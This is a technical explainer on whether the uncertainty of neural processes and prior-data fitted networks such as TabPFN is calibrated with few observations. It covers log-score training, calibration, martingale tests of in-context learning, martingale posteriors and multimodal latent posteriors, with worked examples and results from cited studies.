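# Can a model's uncertainty be trusted after a few observations? Calibration in amortised conditional models

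## What is an amortised conditional model, and what does its uncertainty claim?

An amortised conditional model is a neural network that takes a few observations of something new and returns a probability distribution over what comes next, in a single pass and without retraining. "Conditional" means that the output depends on the observations supplied. "Amortised", a term from accounting, means that the heavy computation happens once, during training, so each later use needs little. The main families are neural processes, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2018, and prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which a group around the University of Freiburg introduced in 2021. The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a small table from the others. People use these models when data are scarce and the stated uncertainty matters as much as the best guess.

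Suppose a survey asks people to choose between a fast, expensive way of travelling and a slow, cheap one. A new person answers five such questions and picks the fast option four times. Without being retrained, the model takes her five answers and a sixth question as input and outputs a probability, say 0.74, that she will pick the fast option.

In the vocabulary of the field this person is a *task*: one unknown function, dataset or person, drawn from a population of such tasks. Her five answered questions are the *context set* and the sixth question is a *target*. (Older papers also call the context set "the observations" or "the training set".) Whatever distinguishes her from other people, here her taste for speed, goes unobserved, and a *latent variable* z stands for it. With x for the target question, y for the answer and C for the context set, the probability the model should return is

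p(y | x, C) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | C) dz

The posterior p(z | C) is how plausible each kind of person is, given the five answers. The factor p(y | x, z) is how likely a person of kind z is to give answer y to question x. The integral averages the second factor over all kinds of person, weighting each kind by its plausibility, and the result is the *posterior predictive distribution*.

Suppose half the population is hurried and half is thrifty. Hurried people pick the fast option 80% of the time and thrifty people 40%, whatever the question. Before a new person answers anything, the forecast probability of a fast choice is 0.6. Four fast choices and one slow one are 5.3 times as probable from a hurried person as from a thrifty one (0.8⁴ × 0.2 against 0.4⁴ × 0.6), so the posterior probability is 84% that the person is hurried and 16% that they are thrifty. The forecast for the sixth question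 is then 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.4, or about 0.74.

That 0.74 combines noise in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty) with ignorance about the task (epistemic uncertainty). Even someone who knew for certain that she is hurried could do no better than 0.8, because hurried people sometimes take the slow train. More answers would not reduce that noise, but they would settle whether she is thrifty instead, which now has a 16% chance. A forecast for one question does not reveal how much of the uncertainty is of each kind, since a person known to pick the fast option exactly 74% of the time would get the same number. The two cases can be distinguished only with more data or by asking about several targets at once.

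The integral is a sum of two terms when there are two kinds of people, but it usually has no closed form for a realistic z. The standard methods approximate it by drawing samples from the posterior in a long random walk (Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC) or by fitting a simpler distribution to it (variational inference). Both start from scratch for every new dataset. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the amortised alternative as moving that computation from test time to a one-time pretraining phase.

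### Inside a neural process

Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, set out the simpler version of the design. A forward pass goes like this:

1. **Encode.** A small network h turns each context pair into a vector, rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ). Every pair goes through the same h.
2. **Pool.** The model averages the vectors into a single code, r = (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n. The average ignores the order of the observations and has the same length for five of them as for fifty, so one network can accept a context set of any size. (Other pooling rules exist, and the choice affects how fast the uncertainty shrinks as observations come in.)
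3. **Decode.** A second network g takes r and a target input x and outputs the parameters of a distribution: a mean and a variance for a continuous outcome, class probabilities for a choice.

In the traveller example, each answered question becomes a vector, and the decoder receives the average of the five vectors along with the sixth question. The computation grows in proportion to the number of context points plus targets. The original form of a Gaussian process, the classical model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions and has an exact posterior, requires computation that grows with the cube of that number.

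Training proceeds in episodes. Each one draws a task from a large collection, picks a random subset of its observations as the context set, and adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability that the model gives to the task's outcomes. The loss is

L = −E[ Σₜ log p(yₜ | xₜ, C) ]

where the expectation runs over tasks and over the random choice of context, and the sum runs over targets. Garnelo and colleagues scored the model on the context points as well as on the held-out ones.

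No posterior appears in this loss. The network learns to hedge because, over many episodes, similar context sets come from different functions, and the logarithm heavily penalises confident errors. One of the 2018 experiments shows this effect. The task was an image of a handwritten digit, and the context set was a few of its pixels. Given only an uninformative black pixel at the edge, the network's prediction corresponded to the average of all the digits in the dataset. With more pixels, the prediction moved towards the particular digit.

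Still, the same paper adds that these models do not implement Bayesian inference directly, and that their outputs need not be consistent with any prior. Consistency with a prior limits how forecasts can change as answers arrive. An exact Bayesian who forecasts 0.74 for the traveller's seventh answer would move to 0.77 if the sixth was fast and to 0.66 if it was slow. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must be 0.74. Training pushes a network towards this agreement but does not enforce it.

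The conditional version also has a gap that no amount of training closes. Given the code r, it predicts every target separately, so the joint probability of several outcomes is a plain product:

p(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₘ, C) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | xₜ, r)

Ignorance about the task is common to all the targets, and a product cannot express it. Ask how probable it is that the traveller picks the fast option on each of the next ten questions. The right answer is 0.84 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.16 × 0.4¹⁰, about 9%. Multiplying the single forecasts gives 0.74¹⁰, about 5%, even though every one of those forecasts is correct. With curves the defect is visible to the eye. Drawing each point independently from its own mean and variance yields a jagged scatter around the average curve, where a coherent sample would be one plausible curve from end to end. (One can get round this by drawing an outcome for one target, adding it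 to the context set as if it were an observation, and predicting the next. With an exact posterior predictive distribution that recipe gives exact joint samples. A trained network offers no such assurance, and the result can depend on the order of the targets.)

*Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) addresses the gap by putting z back into the network. The pooled code r sets the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over z. To make a sample, the model draws z once and decodes every target with it, so each draw of z gives a different whole function. The tutorial *The Neural Process Family* treats the conditional version as the special case in which the distribution over z collapses to a single point.

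The price is a harder objective. The log-likelihood of the targets now contains an integral over z that passes through a nonlinear network, and nobody can compute it exactly. Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead:

E[ Σₜ log p(yₜ | xₜ, z) ] − KL( q(z | C, T) ‖ q(z | C) ), with z drawn from q(z | C, T)

Here q(z | C) is the encoder's distribution over z given only the context set, and q(z | C, T) is its distribution given the context set plus the targets and their outcomes. Those outcomes are available during training but not at test time, when only q(z | C) can be used. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly q(z | C) approximates q(z | C, T), and is zero when they agree. The expectation rewards values of z that explain the targets. The KL term penalises q(z | C) for giving little probability to values of z that q(z | C, T) favours, which pushes the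 network to keep q(z | C) wide when the context set is small.

There is a substitution in that bound that matters for reading the uncertainty. The derivation calls for the true posterior p(z | C), which is intractable, and Garnelo and colleagues put the encoder's own q(z | C) in its place. The spread over z is therefore a learned quantity, and it may or may not match what Bayes' rule would give. So the choice is between an objective that one can compute exactly with independent outputs, and dependent outputs with an approximate objective. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) sorts the field along these lines into conditional and latent-variable neural processes, and adds Gaussian neural processes as a further class. (Readers of the older papers should know that "neural process" on its own often means the latent version.)

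### Prior-data fitted networks

Training on episodes requires a great many tasks, but for most problems no large collection of related datasets exists. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) uses synthetic tasks instead. The designer writes a program that generates random datasets, and that program is the prior. *Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The program draws random inputs and random weights for a small neural network, then runs the inputs through the network to get outputs. Training hides one output, gives the rest to a transformer as the context set, and adjusts the transformer to lower −log of the probability it assigned to the hidden value. Then the program discards the dataset and generates another. TabPFN's more elaborate program builds random causal graphs with noise at every node and takes the table's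 columns from randomly chosen nodes.

Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, write the loss as an average over successive draws of a data-generating process, a dataset size, a context set D of that size, and a target:

L = E[ −log q(y | x, D) ]

This is the same loss that the conditional neural process uses, and minimising it leads to Bayesian predictions. For a fixed context set D and target input x, the hidden outcome y varies across the synthetic datasets that contain them. Its distribution across those datasets is, by definition, p(y | x, D), the posterior predictive distribution under the program's prior. The average loss over those datasets is the cross-entropy between p and the network's prediction q. This equals KL(p ‖ q) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network, so it is smallest when q = p. The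 network never receives the latent variable or forms an explicit posterior over it, but its best possible output is the prediction that such a posterior would give.

The two families have similar structures. A PFN's transformer has no positional encoding, so the order of the context set doesn't affect its predictions. Context points attend to one another, and each target attends only to the context points. The model gives a separate output for each target, and the 5%-for-9% error above applies to PFNs too. For continuous outcomes, the 2021 design replaced the Gaussian with a histogram whose bars are equally probable under the prior, which lets the forecast take almost any shape.

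Müller and colleagues say that neural processes and PFNs differ mainly in their training data, which is real for neural processes and synthetic for PFNs. The distinction isn't strict, since Garnelo's teams also trained on curves from a Gaussian process. The advantage of a synthetic prior is that someone has written it down, so it determines what the network should output for any context set the prior can generate, and we can sometimes check whether the network does so.

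The 2021 check compared the PFN with Gaussian processes with fixed settings, where the exact answer is available, and the PFN's intervals were almost indistinguishable from it. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison under more realistic conditions. It kept the mixed, correlated features of a current tabular prior, generated the labels from a small Bayesian neural network (two hidden layers of 16 units), and compared a PFN with a reference built from 24 MCMC chains per task. The reference was only slightly better. The gap was widest at context sizes that were rare in training, which were small sizes under uniform sampling and large sizes under log-uniform sampling. Some error remained even in bigger models, and predictions still varied between networks that differed only in their training run.

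Hülskamp and colleagues call this shortfall *amortisation error* and separate it from two others. *Prior error* arises when real tasks do not follow the synthetic prior. *Context error* is what even an exact Bayesian pays for having seen only a finite context set, which is ignorance about the task under another name. Pretraining controls only the amortisation error. (A particular failure belongs there too: the original PFN architecture could not count identical observations, so ten heads from a coin looked to it like one.)

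### Calibration, coverage, sharpness and the log score

One traveller's answer cannot show whether 0.74 was right, because a probability is a claim about many cases. Statisticians have several ways to test a forecaster's probabilities against what happens.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model predicts 1,000 choices with probability 0.7 each, about 700 of the predictions should be correct. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) gives nearly the same definition, that events given probability p occur with relative frequency p. A model is calibrated or miscalibrated only with respect to a named population of cases.

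*Coverage* applies the same idea to intervals and sets. It is the share of cases in which the stated interval or set contains the true outcome. If 1,000 intervals are labelled 90% and 820 of them contain the outcome, the coverage is 82% and the intervals are too narrow.

*Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecasts are. A 90% interval of 18 to 22 minutes for a journey is sharper than one of 10 to 30. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. They advise maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

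The *log score* charges the forecaster −log of the probability given to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.74 costs 0.30 if the traveller picks the fast option and 1.35 if she does not. Lower is better. (Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn that part of the literature flips the sign, so that higher is better.)

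Narrow intervals are of little use if they often miss the outcome, as one comparison on tabular data shows. In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared 95% intervals from TabPFN v2.5 with those from a Gaussian process. Their score, where lower is better, adds the width of the interval to 40 times the distance by which the outcome missed it. On a structural buckling problem with 40 low-noise observations, the Gaussian process made much better point predictions, but its intervals scored worse. They averaged only 0.04 standard deviations of the outcome in width, and misses added 1.52, for a total of 1.57. TabPFN's intervals were about 15 times as wide but almost never missed, and scored 0.66. With 160 observations the ranking reversed, because the Gaussian process's narrow intervals now mostly contained the outcome.

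The opposite vice is harder to notice. Return to the population of hurried and thrifty travellers, and compare four ways of forecasting a person's sixth answer:

| Forecaster | Stated probability of "fast" | Observed frequency | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 0.60 | 60% | 0.673 |
| Bets everything on the likelier type, given five answers | 0.80 or 0.40 | 76% or 49% | 0.647 |
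| Averages over both types, given five answers | six values, 0.40 to 0.79 | as stated | 0.628 |
| Knows the person's type | 0.80 or 0.40 | as stated | 0.587 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it ignores all five answers and so cannot tell one traveller from another. The second forecaster is overconfident but scores better because it uses the answers. Choosing between them on calibration alone would therefore favour the worse forecaster. The third row is the posterior predictive distribution. The difference between its score and the last row's, 0.041, is the context error, which measures how much worse predictions are on average with five answers than with the truth about the person. The remaining 0.587 is noise.

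The same thing happens with continuous outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery imagine a weather variable whose value each day has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, where μ changes from day to day with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the day's conditions and always states the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Gneiting et al. simulated 10,000 days and recorded the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. For a calibrated forecaster, those percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and both forecasters' were. But the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals are about 40% wider (4.7 units against 3.3).

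The log score distinguishes these forecasters because it is *strictly proper*, which means that only the true distribution attains the lowest score on average. Waghmare and Ziegel include a version of this result for conditional forecasts. If the forecaster may use some information X, the unique best forecast is the distribution of the outcome given X, except perhaps for values of X that have probability zero. When X is the context set together with the target question, the best forecast is the posterior predictive distribution, which is calibrated and uses all the information in the five answers.

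The log score is also exactly the loss that conditional neural processes and PFNs are trained to minimise. So a forecast of 0.74 amounts to a claim that, among people and questions drawn the same way as the training cases, 74% of those who get this forecast will pick the fast option, and that nobody could use the same five answers to tell which of them are more likely to pick it. The proof covers the minimiser of the average loss over the training distribution, and a trained network only approximates that minimiser.

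## When is such a model calibrated, and on average over what?

Writing out the loss shows how far that claim reaches. For a fixed context set C and target question x, the expected log loss is, as noted above, KL(p ‖ q) plus a constant, where p is the posterior predictive distribution and q the network's output. The constant is the entropy of p, written H(p), because −log q = −log p + log(p/q) and the outcome follows p. Averaging over the training distribution gives

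expected log loss = E[ H( p(· | x, C) ) ] + E[ KL( p(· | x, C) ‖ q(· | x, C) ) ]

The entropy is the average loss of the exact forecast, and no network can lower it because the weights affect only the KL term. Among the traveller forecasters above, the exact Bayesian had an average loss of 0.628, all of it entropy. The forecaster that put all its probability on the likelier type had an average loss of 0.647, so its KL term was 0.019. Someone who saw only the 0.647 could not tell how much of it was avoidable, so a low training loss does not by itself show that a model's uncertainty can be trusted.

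Müller and colleagues prove this for PFNs and add that the best network in the family matches p exactly if some setting of the weights can express p. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Aitchison, who showed in 1975 that the posterior predictive distribution is the closest, in average KL divergence, to the true distribution of a task drawn from the prior. Each task is weighted in that average by its probability under the prior, and the posterior predictive distribution will usually be wrong for any particular task.

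A perfect network is calibrated on average over the training distribution. Wherever it outputs 0.7, the true conditional probability is 0.7, so the outcome occurs in 70% of those cases. The same holds within any group that can be identified from x and the context set C alone, such as people whose answers so far were all yes. Calibration is not guaranteed within groups that cannot be identified this way.

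A real network does not reduce the KL divergence to zero. If its expected loss is 0.01 above the minimum, Pinsker's inequality limits the average error in a yes-or-no probability to √(0.01/2), or about 7 percentage points. The error on a rare context set can be much larger. If the set appears in one episode in a hundred, the network could output 0.13 where 0.76 is right, and the expected loss would rise by only about 0.01.

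### Two kinds of people, one forecast

Suppose half the people in a population are eager and say yes to any question with probability 0.9, while the other half are indifferent and say yes with probability 0.5. The network is trained on this mixture until it predicts as well as possible, and is then given a single answer from a new person, a yes. The probability that this person is eager is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 0.643, so the correct probability that the next answer is yes is 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757.

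Counting people shows what the 0.757 is true of:

| Population | First answer yes | Second answer also yes | Observed frequency | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 eager people | 450 | 405 | 0.900 | 0.757 |
| 500 indifferent people | 250 | 125 | 0.500 | 0.757 |
| Training mixture of all 1,000 | 700 | 530 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Deployed users, 100 eager and 900 indifferent | 540 | 306 | 0.567 | 0.757 |

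The forecast is exactly right on average over the training mixture. It is 14 points too low for eager people and 26 points too high for indifferent people, but the errors cancel because 450 eager people and only 250 indifferent ones give a first yes. Longer training would not help, because a forecaster that sees only a single yes has to give everyone who said it the same number, and no number is right for both groups. If each person's group were known, giving the network that information would fix the problem. Otherwise, calibration over the mixture does not guarantee calibration for the indifferent people in particular.

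The model's implied uncertainty about the person is also right only on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, state the identity behind this: the posterior variance of an unknown parameter, averaged over tasks drawn from the prior and over their data, equals the average squared error of the posterior mean. Here the parameter is the person's probability of saying yes. After one yes, its posterior variance is 0.037. The squared error of the posterior mean is 0.020 for eager people and 0.066 for indifferent ones, which averages to 0.037 over everyone who said yes.

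The last row of the table changes only the mix of users. If 10% of deployed users are eager, a user who says yes first has a one in six chance of being eager, and the correct prediction is 0.567. The network still outputs 0.757 because its weights encode the half-and-half mixture. Of the 540 users who say yes first, it predicts that 409 will say yes again, but only 306 do. The average squared error rises to 0.059 while the implied variance stays at 0.037, so the model is overconfident as well as biased.

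One yes looks the same in either population, so the context set gives no warning. Someone who knew the new mix could replace the prior odds of 1 to 1 by 1 to 9 and recover 0.567. But the types are latent, and their shares are often unknown too. More answers do shrink the damage. After nine yeses in ten answers the network outputs 0.89, and the correct figure for the deployed users is 0.83. (This is a mild mismatch, since training included both kinds of people; tasks unlike any in training are a harder problem.)

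The training distribution can also be narrower than its designer intended. A PFN's program can generate new tasks forever, but a neural process often trains on a fixed collection, and then the average is over that collection. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained small transformers on regression tasks whose coefficients came from a fixed list, drawn from a normal distribution. With eight tasks on the list, the prior they recovered from the trained network was close to those eight tasks and not to the normal distribution, as the log-loss result predicts. With many more tasks, the networks moved towards the posterior for the whole normal distribution, even though memorising the list would still have given a lower expected loss. With 32 tasks, the network first approximated the whole normal distribution, then moved back towards the list as training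 continued. In a model trained on records of real people, the same pattern would mean that forecasts for new people got worse while the training loss fell.

### Does a trained network behave like any Bayesian?

With a toy prior, we can compare a network to the exact answer, but we can't do this for TabPFN or a language model because the implicit prior is unknown or intractable. We can still check whether their forecasts are consistent with *some* prior, though this is a weaker test.

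As the previous section's traveller showed, an exact Bayesian's forecast may move when an answer arrives, but the average of the possible new forecasts must equal the old one. This is the *martingale property*. In the two-population example, the exact forecast moves from 0.757 to 0.806 after a second yes and to 0.606 after a no. Suppose instead that a network moved to 0.85 after a yes and to 0.60 after a no. If it simulated the second answer from its own forecast and added it to the context set, its forecast would rise on average to 0.79, a gain of three points without any new data. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

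They define the property for a sequence of observations Z₁, Z₂, … as

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

so the forecast for the next observation and the forecast for the fiftieth one from now must agree, as long as nothing in between has been observed. Any exchangeable sequence satisfies this. De Finetti's theorem says that an infinite exchangeable sequence always has the form of a Bayesian model, with a latent variable and observations that are independent given it. A model of exchangeable data that fails the martingale test is therefore not Bayesian under any prior.

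Passing the test shows much less. The perfect half-and-half network has the property exactly, yet it overstates the deployed users' share of yeses by 19 percentage points. Ignoring the order of the context set, as TabPFN does by design, doesn't guarantee the property. A rule that always forecasts the share of yeses so far plus two percentage points also ignores the order, but its forecasts drift upwards as its own simulated answers are added to the context.

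Falck and colleagues tested language models, where the context set is a list of examples in the prompt. Their motivating case is a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have been observed and a company asks a language model to fill in the other 50. If the martingale property fails, the prediction for patient 51 can depend on whether the model fills in patient 100 first. The tests used simpler data with known answers: yes/no outcomes with a fixed probability, numbers from a normal distribution, and short texts about whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. The researchers had the model generate many continuations of each starting dataset. They checked whether the average simulated outcome drifted during generation and whether the correlations between outcomes stayed stable, and compared both with the range for an exact Bayesian model under the same procedure.

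On yes/no data with 50 observations, most models stayed within the Bayesian range over 25 simulated outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 simulated outcomes. On normally distributed data, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 failed in other configurations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the clinical texts. In a further test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as observations accumulated, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident in small samples.

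The long continuations are weaker evidence than they look because the chance of an error grows with length. If each simulated outcome has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure is 22% over 25 outcomes and 63% over 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations, but several models failed there too. However, these are language models from 2023 and earlier, trained on text in which order matters. Nobody trained them to predict exchangeable data, so their failure is weak evidence about neural processes or PFNs.

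*Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) uses repeated simulation to check whether a model suits a particular dataset. The model extends the dataset with simulated examples until the extended dataset effectively determines one explanation, then generates fresh data under that explanation. If the model predicts held-out real data much less well than this fresh data, its implicit Bayesian model probably does not fit the task. The check assumes that the model is at least approximately exchangeable, which Falck and colleagues had questioned.

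In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much this worsens their predictions. They use the decomposition from the start of this section. When the data follow the Bayesian reference model, a predictor's total excess log loss over that reference equals the sum of its KL divergences from it, so order effects matter only through what they add to that sum. After 256 yes/no examples, the gap per prediction was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. (Forecasting a probability of 0.56 when the correct one is 0.50 adds about 0.011 bits of expected loss.) Both figures were measured with very long context sets and after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's forecasts. In a simple regression task, the 7B model's gap was 0.39 bits after 25 examples and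 0.13 after 100, so the small gaps at 256 examples do not carry over to a handful of observations.

For networks trained like a PFN, the most direct evidence comes from Aswadi and colleagues. They trained one transformer on yes/no sequences whose underlying rate was uniform between 0 and 1. After 32 outcomes, 5 of them yes, its simulated continuations implied a posterior over the rate that was close to the exact one. The regression network with eight tasks also matched its exact posterior on data from those tasks. On data from a task outside the list, the recovered posterior matched neither the posterior based on the list nor the one based on the wider population. Aswadi and colleagues cannot say whether the network stopped being Bayesian there or their recovery method failed. The test cannot be run on some models, because it requires the model to generate its own future data. *Is In-Context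 Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) reports this problem for DPT, a transformer for decision problems whose martingale property cannot be checked directly.

### From the next outcome to a mean or a coefficient

Many users of these models want to know something other than the next outcome. A commuter may care about the average journey time on a route, and a researcher may want to know how many minutes each extra kilometre adds. The posterior predictive distribution does not give the uncertainty about either.

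A forecast for tomorrow's journey with mean 20 minutes and standard deviation 5 could come from a route whose average is known to be exactly 20, with daily noise of 5. It could also come from a route with daily noise of 3 and an average known only to within a standard deviation of 4, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. The 90% interval for the average journey is the single value 20 for the first route and about 13 to 27 for the second, so the forecast alone doesn't determine that interval. A regression coefficient has the same problem, and a further one because it describes how outcomes change across many values of x and TabPFN has no internal parameter that corresponds to it.

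What separates the two routes is the joint behaviour of many journeys. The average of the next 100 has a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes on the well-known route and 4 on the other. *Martingale posteriors*, which Fong, Holmes and Walker introduced, exploit this by simulation:

1. Draw an outcome from the model's forecast and add it to the context set as if it were real.
2. Repeat with the enlarged context set until the dataset is very long.
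3. Compute the quantity of interest, such as a mean or a coefficient, on the completed dataset.
4. Start again from the original observations, many times over. The spread of the computed values is the uncertainty.

Simulating further answers from an exact posterior predictive distribution recovers the ordinary Bayesian posterior, by a theorem of Doob's. In the two-population example, if we simulate thousands of further answers after one yes, the share of yeses settles near 0.9 in 64% of the runs and near 0.5 in the other 36%. These percentages are the posterior probabilities of the two types.

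A trained network is not exact, and researchers disagree about what to do about it. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Martingale Posterior Neural Processes*, built the property into the architecture. Their neural process generates all its simulated observations at once, from random noise, through a network that treats them symmetrically. The simulated set is exchangeable by construction, and each draw of it, pooled with the real context set, gives a different plausible function. (They had to add a term to the loss to stop the network from ignoring the simulated points.)

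In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) cite the failures that Falck and colleagues found and use the PFN only once. They take the first forecast from TabPFN, then update it by a fixed formula that moves a small share of the probability towards each simulated outcome. The formula has the martingale property exactly. The procedure takes seconds, but the formula, not the network, determines how fast the forecast settles. Its step sizes depend on the number of observations and features, so the two journeys above would get the same interval for their average if they had the same amount of data. In Nagler and Rügamer's experiments, a standard alternative schedule for the step sizes led to severe undercoverage.

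Ng and colleagues instead use TabPFN at every step. Their method, TabMGP, adds 500 rows to the table, drawing the features of each new row from the rows it already has and using TabPFN to generate the outcome. It then fits an ordinary linear or logistic regression to the completed table, and does all this 100 times. Each sample takes 70 to 200 seconds, so the method gives up much of the speed that amortisation was supposed to provide.

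| Source and method | Quantity | Settings | Target coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues, TabMGP | linear-regression coefficients | 16 | 95% | 90–100% |
| Ng and colleagues, TabMGP | logistic-regression coefficients | 14 | 95% | 78–100% |
| Nagler and Rügamer, one TabPFN forecast plus formula | 90th percentile given x | 8 | 90% | 79–99% |
| Nagler and Rügamer, one TabPFN forecast plus formula | median given x | 8 | 90% | 70–100% |
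| Nagler and Rügamer, TabPFN refitted on resampled data | 90th percentile given x | 8 | 90% | 57–90% |

Ng and colleagues computed each TabMGP figure from 100 datasets drawn from one fixed population. This is a harder test than calibration averaged over a prior, and TabMGP mostly does well. Its lowest coverage was 78%, on simulated yes/no data with 100 observations. On the simulated linear problems, coverage of 99% or 100% means the sets were wider than necessary. But the comparison with a standard Bayesian posterior makes TabMGP look better than it should. That posterior covered the truth only 9% of the time on one wine dataset, but its prior was centred on an estimate from the same data, so it used the data twice.

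The true percentile of a real dataset is unknown, so Nagler and Rügamer substituted the prediction of a second PFN with access to the other 80% of the data. Any bias shared by both networks would therefore not show up as a miss in their real-data figures. In their simulations, where the truth is known, coverage was close to the 90% target but fell to about 80% in some settings with 50 observations.

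The theory does not explain why TabMGP works as well as it does. The martingale property guarantees that the simulated datasets converge to a limit. A relaxed version allows the average forecast to drift at each step, as long as the drifts add up to a finite total. Ng and colleagues checked the relaxed version on TabPFN by extending a table of 100 rows to 1,100, and the accumulated drift did not clearly level off. They could not tell whether this was real, because beyond 1,000 rows any drift was smaller than the network's numerical precision. Aswadi and colleagues report that similar tests of TabPFN by Fortini and colleagues were also inconclusive, because they need so many simulations.

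Ng and colleagues conclude that the existing sufficient conditions for a valid posterior are probably stricter than necessary, because TabPFN's coverage is good even though nobody can verify that it meets them. This is a reasonable conclusion from the 30 settings they tested, but it does not guarantee good coverage in a new one. In place of a proof, they recommend checking that the coefficients stop changing as the simulated table grows, which took 500 rows in most settings and up to 1,000 in the slower ones. But the coefficients can stabilise with a spread that is too narrow, and only measuring coverage would reveal this. Someone with a single new table can run the stability check but cannot measure coverage, because that requires knowing the true coefficients.

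## What happens to the uncertainty when only a few observations are given?

With few observations, the correct posterior is usually wide and often has several peaks. The prior matters more when the posterior is wide, which is why training on the wrong mix of eager and indifferent people did more damage after one answer than after ten. A latent neural process normally can't represent several peaks, because it approximates its posterior with a single Gaussian. In many standard models the posterior approaches a Gaussian as observations accumulate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem), so this approximation works best when data are plentiful.

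### Several peaks, one Gaussian

When a model completes a handwritten digit from a few known pixels, as in the 2018 experiments, several digits may be possible. In an example from *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (Naderiparizi, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), the known pixels rule out only 1, 5 and 6. A good model should then complete the image sometimes as a sharp 3 and sometimes as a sharp 7, but never as a blend of the two. More pixels rule out more digits, until only the style of the handwriting is uncertain.

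Suppose the observed pixels are equally consistent with a 4 and a 9, and z is a single number. The correct posterior has two equal peaks, one at −2, where z decodes to a 4, and one at 2, where it decodes to a 9, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance as this posterior is centred at 0 and has a standard deviation of 2.02. About 38% of its draws fall between −1 and 1, where the correct posterior has less than 0.1% of its probability, and the decoder still produces an image from each of these draws. A narrow Gaussian around −2 would avoid this gap but rule out the 9.

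The training objective partly determines which of these errors a network makes. The 2018 objective contains the term KL( q(z | C, T) ‖ q(z | C) ), averaged over the possible completions of the image. With q(z | C, T) held fixed, the Gaussian that minimises this average matches the mean and variance of all the completions taken together, so the objective favours the wide Gaussian. The standard variational objective, which Naderiparizi and colleagues recommend instead, measures the divergence in the other direction. It penalises draws that fall where the posterior has little probability, so it favours the narrow Gaussian.

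The encoder and decoder train together, so the network can partly avoid the problem by learning a convenient arrangement of digits in z. If every negative value of z decoded to a 4 and every positive value to a 9, a single Gaussian around zero could cover both digits. But another handful of pixels might leave 4 and 7 as the possible digits, or 3, 5 and 8, and the same arrangement has to work for all these cases.

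Naderiparizi and colleagues replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture. One network takes the pooled code plus random noise and outputs a vector ψ. A second takes ψ and the code and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian over z. Each draw of the noise gives a different Gaussian, so the overall distribution

q(z | C) = ∫ q(z | ψ, C) q(ψ | C) dψ

can have many peaks. Its density has no closed form, so training uses a lower bound that averages the density over several draws of ψ. The method is called semi-implicit variational inference.

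### Pooling, and what "calibrated" meant in 2020

The same researchers also replaced the encoder's mean pooling with max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each component across the context points instead of the average. Adding a pixel can then only raise the components of the code or leave them unchanged. The part of the network that sets the spread of z therefore has a fairly simple function to learn, in which the spread falls as the components rise. With mean pooling, the code can approach that of the full image from any direction, and the spread must shrink along all of them. Naderiparizi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why max pooling worked better.

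The comparison used log-likelihood on held-out images, with context sets of 1 to 199 pixels. Log-likelihood is the log score with its sign flipped, so higher is better. The models compared included the attentive neural process, in which each target attends to individual context points.

| Model | Handwritten digits | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.96 ± 0.12 | 2.91 ± 0.30 |
| Max pooling | 1.07 ± 0.11 | 3.17 ± 0.30 |
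| Max pooling with mixture posterior | 0.99 ± 0.25 | 2.99 ± 0.39 |
| Attentive neural process | 0.55 ± 0.12 | 1.81 ± 0.18 |

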